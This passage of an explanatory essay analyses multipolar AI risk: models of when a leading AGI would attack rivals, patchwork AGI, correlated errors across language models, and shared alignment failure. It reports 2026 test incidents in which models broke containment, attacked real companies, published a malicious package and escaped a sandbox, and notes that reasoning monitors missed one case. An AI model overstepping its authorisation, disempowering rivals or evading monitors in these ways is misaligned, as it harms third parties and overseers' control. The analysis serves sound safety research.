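- **Lag time** is how long after the first AGI the second one begins its takeoff.
- **Attack time** is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time** is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and put up a defence.

The leader can attack at the earliest after takeoff time plus attack time. The follower can have a defence ready after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so one system prevails if:

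attack time < lag time + defence time

An attack here means any action that would permanently disempower a rival that had no defence against it. The quickest kind would probably be a cyberattack that deleted a rival's models or secretly sabotaged their training. Gaining control through elections or by buying up the world's chips would take much longer.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model each with a normal distribution. In one example, the means are 60 for lag, 6 for attack and 3 for defence (in days, say), with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. Lag plus defence exceeds attack by 57 days on average, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 1² + 1²), or about 3.3 days. The probability that one system prevails is therefore almost 1.

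In the other example, the means are 15, 30 and 3 days and the standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1 days. Attack now takes 12 days longer on average than lag and defence together, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 days, so the probability falls to about 0.003.

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not forecasts. The second result depends on knowing the attack time quite precisely. If the standard deviation of the attack time were 15 days instead of 3, the probability that one system prevails would rise from 0.3% to about 22%.

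Takeoff time cancels out in the model, which implies that the shape of the takeoff does not matter. This contradicts Bostrom's example. Bostrom seems more likely to be right, because the model assumes that any completed defence works, however much more capable the attacker is. A far more capable AI might plan attacks faster and break through defences that would have stopped an equal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of the takeoff could matter if the chance of success depended on relative capability.

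### Whether the leader would attack

The simplest version of the model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can. In a later version, the leader compares the value it puts on three outcomes: winning, attacking and failing, and leaving its rival alone. If p is its estimated probability of success, it attacks when:

p > (value of not attacking − value of failure) / (value of victory − value of failure)

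Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader and leaving the rival alone is worth 60. If a failed attack would bring severe retaliation and be worth 0, the leader attacks only if its chance of success is above 60%. If a failed attack would do the leader little harm and be worth 55, a chance above about 11% is enough.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leading AI to attack its rival unless failure carries a substantial penalty. If left alone, the rival could interfere with the leader's goals, or overtake it and attack first. They also doubt that a bargain would prevent an attack. The rival could offer concessions, but the leader would still gain from attacking afterwards, and neither could easily verify the other's strength or intentions. That could change if the AIs could make binding promises, or if trade between them were valuable enough.

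The prediction depends heavily on defining AGI as power-seeking. An AI that didn't want power might have no reason to attack, and one under a company's control might attack only if the company told it to. The law would usually deter companies, but it might not deter governments at war. The model describes what could happen if alignment failed or an aggressive controller ordered an attack, but it doesn't estimate the probability of either.

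Uncertainty about who is ahead makes an attack less attractive, since an AI that wrongly thinks it is leading could be attacked before it is ready. Having more rivals also makes an attack less attractive. If an attacker has an 80% chance of beating each of four rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all four is only 41%. But if all four use the same vulnerable software, one method might work on all of them, and the attacker's chance of beating all four could be close to 80%.

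### Coalitions, chips and security

A leader that can defeat any one rival may still lose to several together. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player who gets ahead can use the extra land and income to grow faster. That is usually enough to beat computer opponents, but human opponents notice and join forces against the leader.

Suppose a leading AI has 40 units of power and three rivals have 20 each. The rivals have 60 in total, so a coalition could contain the leader. If the leader doubles its power every year and the rivals grow by 50%, the leader has 80 units to their 90 after one year, and 160 to their 135 after two. The rivals must therefore notice the threat, agree to cooperate and act before the second year is over. They have time if growth is slow, but might not if the leader grows rapidly in secret. The leader could also offer one of them a separate deal.

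Human empires and companies become harder to manage as they grow, because their members misunderstand each other and pursue their own interests. Copies of one AI could exchange information much faster than people can and might have fewer conflicting aims. If so, a leading AI system might keep growing well past the size at which human organisations struggle. It could then outgrow every possible coalition of rivals without launching a surprise attack.

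Chips and electricity limit how quickly one system could pull ahead. The world's stock of AI computing power doubles about every seven months, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company with an eighth of that capacity, roughly what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, would need nearly six months to reach half even if it bought every new chip. Data centres also need power, land and permission. Developers cancelled at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

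Slow construction is good evidence against a sudden takeover of the physical supply of computing power. It is weaker evidence against a lead based on better software, since a company can install a more efficient program on chips it already has. How much slow construction protects rivals therefore depends on whether progress requires large experiments.

Better security could protect companies behind the leader more directly, by reducing the time needed to defend against attacks. Attackers have the advantage when both sides put in little effort. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of having fixed the one the attacker found. But a defender that finds and fixes all 100 is safe. AI could make that thorough a search practical, even for a company slightly behind the leader, which would still have a very capable model.

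The leader's AI could search for flaws too, and it might find some that the follower's AI cannot recognise. Defenders also have to install their fixes before an attack. Security therefore helps rivals most if they strengthen their systems well in advance and the gap in capability stays small.

The leading companies are close to each other, and for now that is a better reason to expect continued rivalry than any of these defences. That reason could disappear within months if one company were first to reach the point where AI contributes enough to research to make acceleration self-sustaining.

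### General ability from many limited agents

The race described so far assumes that some company builds a single system with general ability. In his Comprehensive AI Services model, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from many AI services working together, each with a limited task. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) presents a related idea, the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which holds that the ability to do everything people routinely do may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

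In their example, one agent coordinates the work on a financial report. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse them. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

The best argument for a patchwork of AI systems is that cheap specialist models can undercut a frontier model on simple tasks. Shared communication standards also make it easier for agents from different companies to find and hire each other. The patchwork could include people who do physical work or narrow expert tasks, while AI sets the goals and coordinates everyone.

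Tomašev and colleagues think such a network could become generally capable either gradually, as its agents gained new skills, or suddenly, if someone introduced a better way to divide the work. Tests of individual agents might not reveal the change. The researchers suggest monitoring which tasks groups of agents can do that no member can do alone, and whether some groups form stable, closely connected clusters.

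The case for specialists was stronger when individual models were weaker. Tomašev and colleagues note that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By 2026, according to test results reviewed by Cunningham and colleagues, the best models generally beat human researchers on some optimisation problems, even when the humans had 8 to 40 hours. If general models keep improving at such tasks, customers may need specialists mainly to save money.

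A patchwork could also be less plural than it looks. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in agents that are copies of one base model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. But then a thousand specialised agents could all depend on one company. Even if the agents came from many companies, whoever controlled the software that assigned tasks might be able to exclude competitors or direct the whole network. The network could also improve itself, since some of its agents could do AI research. The patchwork view strongly challenges the idea that general ability must come from one all-purpose model, but it leaves open whether one owner could end up with decisive power.

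## Why separately built models make the same mistakes

Agents that run on the same model share its blind spots. Models from rival companies also often fail on the same questions, even though each company trains its own. A customer who puts a question to three of them therefore can't count on one being right when the others are wrong.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good models often agree because both are right, so a better test is how often they agree when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. The other leaderboard covered 349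 models and 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong options. There, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed on more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had already been resolved. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs. Spiro concludes that the models amount to a single oracle with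 some noise.

Those correlations exaggerate how similar the models are, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters picked every forecast at random between 40% and 60%, on questions where half the answers were yes, their forecasts would be unrelated. Their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.99, because both forecasts would be far too low whenever the answer was yes and far too high whenever it was no. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

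### Rivers, oaks and serendipity

Different models also give similar responses when there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It measured their similarity with software that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Asked to advertise iPhone cases, a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

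Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. But the original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. The river also remained common, appearing in 80.5% of the time metaphors they collected from 15 newer models.

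In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids similarity scores by asking 105 models for single-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When the models could choose any word, 46% of their answers were "serendipity". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable human data. These answers aren't mistakes, but they suggest that separately trained models share many habits.

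### Where the likeness comes from

**Training data.** Developers draw on many of the same texts. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that the developers of GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba all used parts of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. All of these models could learn the same error from the archive. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes 12,000 answers that models from four companies gave about 300 writing systems. The models differed in accuracy, but their errors were skewed in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. Shared source texts are a plausible explanation, though nobody varied the training data to test it.

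Gaps in the data can matter as much as errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* analyses what happens when a rare kind of case is missing from a shared dataset. Suppose one job applicant in 1,000 has an unusual but excellent qualification. The chance that a dataset of 1,000 applicants includes nobody with it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If three companies train on this dataset, there is a 37% chance that all three lack such an example. If each collects its own data on 1,000 applicants, the chance is 0.37³, or about 5%. Retraining on the same data can correct chance errors from training, but it can't supply the missing example.

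Even models trained on different texts may turn out alike. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tracked models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters as they trained on two different datasets, and found that their behaviour changed in much the same way throughout. Three simple properties explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. Any large sample of English probably has similar statistics, so a developer may need very different data, not just different web pages, to get a different model.

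**Architecture.** Most large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Michaelov and colleagues also tested models built on two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, and these developed in the same way as the transformers.

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how much attention models pay to each word of a document. Agreement was 0.97 between a base model and its chat version, 0.79 between models from different developers with the same architecture, and 0.76 between models that differed in developer, data and how they split up text. Sharing an architecture therefore seems to add little. Kim and colleagues did find that it raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points among open-weight models, but models with the same architecture often also share a base model.

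Measures of internal similarity between models can also be misleading. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained models scored 0.86 on a standard measure, compared with 0.61 for trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing and can't share beliefs, so a high score on this measure is poor evidence of shared mistakes.

After the first stage of training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example conversations, then train it further with ratings or automatic checks of its answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) compared versions of four open models saved after each stage. Each model's answers were already very similar to each other after the example conversations. The feedback stages, which many researchers have blamed for making models bland and repetitive, added only a little more similarity.

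Fortier and colleagues then tested whether the example conversations had created the sameness. They fine-tuned a base model on about 1,000 examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model never used the sandwich, and 48% of its metaphors about time still featured a river. When they instead added a comparison that the model already favoured, it became much more common. They conclude that the first stage of training creates the preferences and that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens them. (Repeating the odd example five to seven times did eventually work.)

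These tests measured how much one model repeats itself, but Parikh found the same pattern when comparing models with each other. Fine-tuning on examples did the most to move a model towards other models' answers, and later stages changed little. Word frequency alone doesn't explain which answer is most common. If models named things in proportion to how often the words appear in text, they would give the top answer about 12% of the time, but they gave it 63% of the time.

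**Shared benchmarks.** Developers who judge their models by the same tests may all fix the weaknesses those tests reveal and miss the rest, and leaderboards can encourage this. There is less direct evidence for this explanation than for the others. More accurate models agree with each other more, which is consistent with it, but that could also be because they absorbed more of the same data.

Tests can also make models look more alike than they are. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined multiple-choice answers from 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors was a preference for certain answer letters, though this pattern depended on one very small model.

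Models can make the same mistakes because they share a base model or because one was distilled from another. Kim and colleagues examined two Llama models, one apparently built from the other, that gave the same answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although neither company had publicly described any connection between the models.

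Distillation can pass on errors because a student model trained on a teacher's answers learns the wrong ones along with the right ones. It can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model, so distillation between models with different bases probably spreads mainly what the text contains. Jiang and colleagues suggest that model-written training data might explain some of the likeness between different companies' models, but the companies keep the details secret.

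Company-specific factors seem to explain only a small part of why models make the same mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine companies. On a mix of easier tests, the average correlation in errors was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Most of the correlation must therefore come from something the companies have in common, which could be their data or the test questions themselves.

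### Hard questions or shared flaws

Independent models can seem to share flaws because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each have a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 30% chance with a hard one. On a test with equal numbers of both, they will both fail on 25% of the questions on average, compared with the 16% you would expect from their overall scores of 60%.

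Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, corrects for this. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version used in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. If a is 1 and θ is 0.38, the model has a 90% chance of answering an easy question (d = 0.9) correctly and a 30% chance on a hard one (d = −0.9), as in the example. Excess agreement is agreement beyond what these probabilities predict.

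*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* applies this method to the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. Accounting for difficulty greatly reduced the excess agreement, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The calculation treated each answer option as a separate item, so it also accounted for wrong options that nearly every model is prone to choose.

The paper's second result complicates this apparent refutation of the claim that models share flaws. Each question's difficulty is based on the models' own answers, so a question counts as hard if most of the models in the study get it wrong. Suppose five near-copies of one model all fail the same 30 questions out of 100. An analyst with only those five models will conclude that the 30 questions are hard and find no excess agreement. If the analyst adds five models that answer most of the 30 correctly,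 the questions will look easier, and the analyst will find excess agreement among the near-copies.

The same thing happened with real models. When the researchers compared only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, they could not distinguish the excess agreement from noise. It became visible as they added models from other companies. In a separate test, 40 income-prediction programs of the same type looked independent until the researchers added other types. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the models being compared are alike.

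The paper proves that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so statistics alone can't settle the matter, however much data there is. Someone has to decide which causes of agreement don't count as monoculture. The paper leaves open whether the models on the mostly proprietary leaderboard are independent or too alike for the method to work. On the mostly open-weight leaderboard, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and families better than their skill in particular subjects, which the paper takes as evidence of some real monoculture.

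Other attempts to correct for differences between questions have also found some remaining similarity in models' mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of questions and adjusted for how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other models. Agreement on wrong answers stayed above chance, even among the pairs of models whose writing differed most. But their baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't fully adjust for question difficulty.

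*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.84 among the best models on 62 tasks, after adjusting for how all the models did on each task. Because that adjustment included weaker models, the correlation may partly reflect a general difference between strong and weak models.

### Why the cause matters less to a user

Three models might all misread a contract because a clause is hard, or because they learned the same error from the same web page. The client gets three wrong answers in both cases, so anyone who relies on several models needs to know how often they fail together, whatever the reason.

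Chen tested 67 models from 21 companies on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, though any errors in the answer key would inflate this figure. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, all 67 would be expected to fail together on only 2.3% of the problems.

How often pairs of models fail together can be a poor guide to how often larger groups do. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of the questions, as expected if their errors were independent. If all three are independent, they all fail on 12.5% of the questions. But they could instead all fail on 25%, with exactly one of them failing on each of the other questions, and every pair would still be wrong together on a quarter.

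Multiple-choice tests can also hide joint failures, since one of many models may guess correctly. On 79 difficult science questions with answer options, each question had at least one model that got it right. When Chen removed the options, all the models got the same ten questions wrong.

The remedy depends on the cause. If a question is hard for any system trained on human writing, the user needs a better model or a check that doesn't depend on a model. If the models share a gap in their training data, a model trained on different data could answer correctly.

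### What another supplier adds

Switching to a different company's model reduces shared errors, but not by much. Chen compared three answers from the best single model with one answer each from three different models of similar accuracy. The mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. Mixing models without matching them for accuracy usually made results worse. On a hard test, majority votes among three models scored 10 points below the best of the three on average, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

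Adding more models may not reduce errors they all share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging all 15 answers would have cut the typical error to about a quarter of its size. On the main set of questions, averaging did not reduce it at all. Models from the same family were no more alike than models from different families.

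Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. With 20 different models, about 20% got none, roughly the share expected if five or six employers chose at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so good employers would have rejected them too.

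Gorecki and Hardt (2025) reached a more moderate conclusion in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, which covered 50 models, six prediction tasks and four versions of the prompt. They found that models are similar but that rejection by every model is rare. Each employer in the simulation turned away three quarters of applicants, which may explain part of the difference. They also found that changing the prompt produced some variety even within one model.

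Asking a model directly for varied answers can work better than adding suppliers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which chatbot answers they preferred. People's preferences varied widely, but the English answers of 21 models nearly all favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values 15% of the time, compared with 60% when they asked the model for four answers that represented diverse values. Answers from one model prompted this way were much more useful for teaching models about people's differing preferences than ordinary answers from all 21.

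Such prompts bring out knowledge a model already has. They can produce a new metaphor or a different moral view, but they can't supply a fact missing from the training data.

Customers who want independent answers could choose models by how differently they behave instead of by brand. In Tieman and Markou's study, the least similar pairs of models had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports a test of 12 models on common-sense problems, in which the weaker open-weight models mostly failed on the same items, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least like any other model's. Adding one model with unusual failures may therefore help more than adding several typical models.

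To reduce the errors that nearly all models share, developers would probably have to change the data used in the first stage of training. They could use records that are not on the public web, or collect new examples of rare cases. That costs far more than downloading the web pages everyone else uses, and a company may not earn more from a model just because its errors differ from those of other models.

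## What shared flaws do to the risk of alignment failure

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions or interests of the people it is supposed to serve because of goals or habits it acquired in training. For example, a model that lies about a contract clause it has read correctly has an alignment failure, while misreading the clause would be an ordinary mistake. If separately built models share ordinary mistakes, they may share alignment failures too.

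Such failures could do great harm even if no AI tried to take over. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that people could lose this control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

A world with several AI systems faces two dangers: that all of them fail together, leaving no working system to correct the others, and that at least one fails, which becomes more likely with every system added. Making the systems more different from each other reduces the first danger but increases the second.

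### A common-cause calculation

Suppose five developers each release a system with a 10% chance of an alignment failure. If the failures are independent, there is a 0.001% chance (0.1⁵) that all five fail and a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one does.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that all five share one fate, perhaps because their developers rely on the same training method, which works for all of them or for none. If n is the number of systems, p is each one's chance of failure and c is the chance of a shared fate, then:

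P(all fail) = cp + (1 − c)pⁿ

P(at least one fails) = cp + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

The table gives the results for five systems with a 10% chance of failure each.

| Chance of a shared fate | All five fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 41% |
| 30% | 3% | 32% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Each system is equally reliable in every row, and the average number of failures is always 0.5. A shared cause only produces correlated failure, meaning that systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Even a 1% chance that the five systems all succeed or all fail together makes it about 100 times as likely that all five fail.

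Adding developers barely reduces the risk from a shared cause of failure. If there is a 30% chance that all systems share the same fate, increasing their number to ten leaves the chance that all fail at 3% and raises the chance that at least one fails from 32% to 49%.

Nobody knows the real value of c. Researchers have measured correlations between models' wrong answers, but c can't be estimated from these, because two models could make the same factual errors without having the same goals.

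### Whether the other systems can contain a failure

Four working systems might be able to stop a fifth from doing serious harm. For example, one company's model might find a backdoor that another company's model had written into a program. In that case, the main danger is that all five fail. But if a single failing system could do irreversible harm before anyone reacted, such as by helping to release a dangerous virus, the main danger is that at least one fails.

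Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Let u be the chance that, when only some of the five systems fail, the working ones cannot contain the failure. The table shows the overall risk of disaster.

| Systems | u = 10% | u = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Five, independent | 4% | 20% |
| Five, with a 30% chance of a shared fate | 6% | 17% |
| One | 10% | 10% |

The order reverses when u is about 24%. Below that, five independent systems are safer than one, and any shared cause makes them less safe. Above it, having five systems is worse than having one, and it helps if they share a fate. So anyone who argues for more variety on grounds of safety also has to argue that other systems, or people, could usually contain a single failure. (The timing of attacks and defences, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model, is one part of that question.)

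### Ten per cent of many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to argue that a world with many superintelligent AIs would probably be safer than a world with one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned. If many AIs coexist, the law of large numbers implies that about 10% of them will be aligned, so humanity will have some powerful allies. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition of AIs, as small countries do in international politics.

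The argument works only if the AIs' alignment outcomes are largely independent. If each of 100 AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that none is aligned is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If there is a 30% chance that all 100 are aligned or misaligned together, the chance that none is aligned is about 27% (0.3 × 0.9), and it would still be 27% with a million AIs. If they are certain to be aligned or misaligned together, it is 90%, the same as with a single AI.

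Independence isn't enough either, because having 10% of the AIs aligned may be too few. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humanity may survive as long as a critical mass of the AIs is aligned. If the critical mass were 20 out of 100, independent AIs would reach it only about 0.2% of the time, while 100 AIs that were either all aligned or all misaligned would reach it 10% of the time. Independence makes the aligned share predictable, which helps people only if that share is large enough to protect them.

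Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their conclusion tentative, mainly because a long conflict between AIs could kill human bystanders even if many of the AIs were aligned. Their argument seems to support variety in how developers align their systems more than it supports having more developers, since fifty companies that all use the same flawed method would add little safety.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

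Engineers faced a similar problem decades ago, when they hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program. A computer would run all the versions and use the majority's answer. If three versions failed independently, each once in 1,000 cases, a given pair would fail together only once in a million.

In the 1980s, for *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar signals whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those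 of a program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others each succeeded in more than 99% of cases. But in some cases, eight programs failed at once. Even if each of the 27 had failed independently 1% of the time, the chance of eight failing together in at least one of a million cases would have been about 1 in 5,000.

The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures to similar readings of ambiguous specifications, similar designs and similar reasoning. Knight and Leveson's specification was less ambiguous than most, because they had rewritten it after an earlier study exposed its problems.

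*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later research which found that running several versions may still improve reliability by a useful amount when their failures are not independent. Some engineers avoided relying on a majority. Swedish State Railways, for example, ran two programs to control signals and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. This protects passengers when only one program fails, but not when both give the same wrong answer. It also requires a safe default, and it isn't obvious what that would be for AI systems that run much of an economy.

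### Outages from shared software

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st piece of data where the program supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, which had separately chosen the same product. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

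The outage at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 began in a system that Amazon had designed to survive failures. Several copies of one program, running in separate groups of data centres in Virginia, kept the internet addresses of a widely used database up to date. One copy was running late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date. This left the database without a working address and disrupted services including Snapchat and Signal. Full recovery took about 15 hours.

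In both cases, one supplier's fault disabled many organisations that looked independent. But the failures were obvious within minutes, and engineers knew what a working system should look like. A shared alignment failure could be much harder to notice, since the systems might keep doing useful work.

### The test incidents of 2026

AI developers had their own shared failure in 2026, when models from several companies broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and find hidden information. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company called Irregular, had an open connection.

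In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name and got into a database of several hundred rows. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic later found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026.

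Other developers then disclosed similar cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access too. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Google's model guessed passwords in one case, and in the other two it used login details it found in a public repository.

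The open connection was clearly a shared cause. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to a single test scenario, for which its engineers had invented a company name without noticing that it matched a real web address. Anthropic, Google and Meta are separate companies, but they all depended on the same evaluator to keep their models contained.

It is harder to judge whether the models also shared a flaw. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

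The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it. The internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. Google says its model stopped in all three cases. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Models from one company can therefore differ a great deal, and the newer Claude models may behave more like a rival's model than like Mythos 5.

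A separate test suggests that the behaviour did not depend on Irregular's error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again acted without authorisation. ComplexDiscovery reports that the institute counted 19 such actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In another incident, with a different cause, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a closed test environment and then entered Hugging Face's systems.

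These incidents are good evidence that one supplier's mistake can break the containment of several developers' models. They are much weaker evidence of shared misalignment. The developers had told the models to attack something, at least some of the models were running without their usual safeguards, and Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic searched its own training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, so nobody can say whether other developers' training has the same problem.

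Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One set of monitors, which examines a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitors made the same mistake as the model. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour.

### When everyone chooses the best product

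Companies may share a flaw because each sensibly chose the best product available. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 how this can leave all of them worse off. In their model, which Hedden and Raghavan explain, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own algorithm or with a more accurate one that both can use.

Suppose there are three applicants and only one is good. A firm's own algorithm ranks the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The shared algorithm ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the good applicant.

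| | Rival uses its own algorithm | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own algorithm | 41% | 38% |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 48% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the shared algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, the chance that either of them hires the good applicant is 80%, compared with 82.5% when each uses its own. If the first firm overlooks the good applicant, a second firm using the shared algorithm can only take the next name on the same list, instead of making a fresh judgment with its own algorithm.

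Something similar could happen with AI safety. Every developer might reasonably hire the best evaluator or adopt the best-tested training method, and all of them would then miss whatever that evaluator or method missed.

The loss in the example is small, and Hedden and Raghavan describe later work that found a general limit on such losses. If firms can freely choose between shared and independent sources of information, they obtain at least half of the best possible total value, and usually come much closer to it. This result is more reassuring for hiring, where an average measures the outcome well, than for alignment, where the main concern is a rare disaster.

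### What variety adds over time

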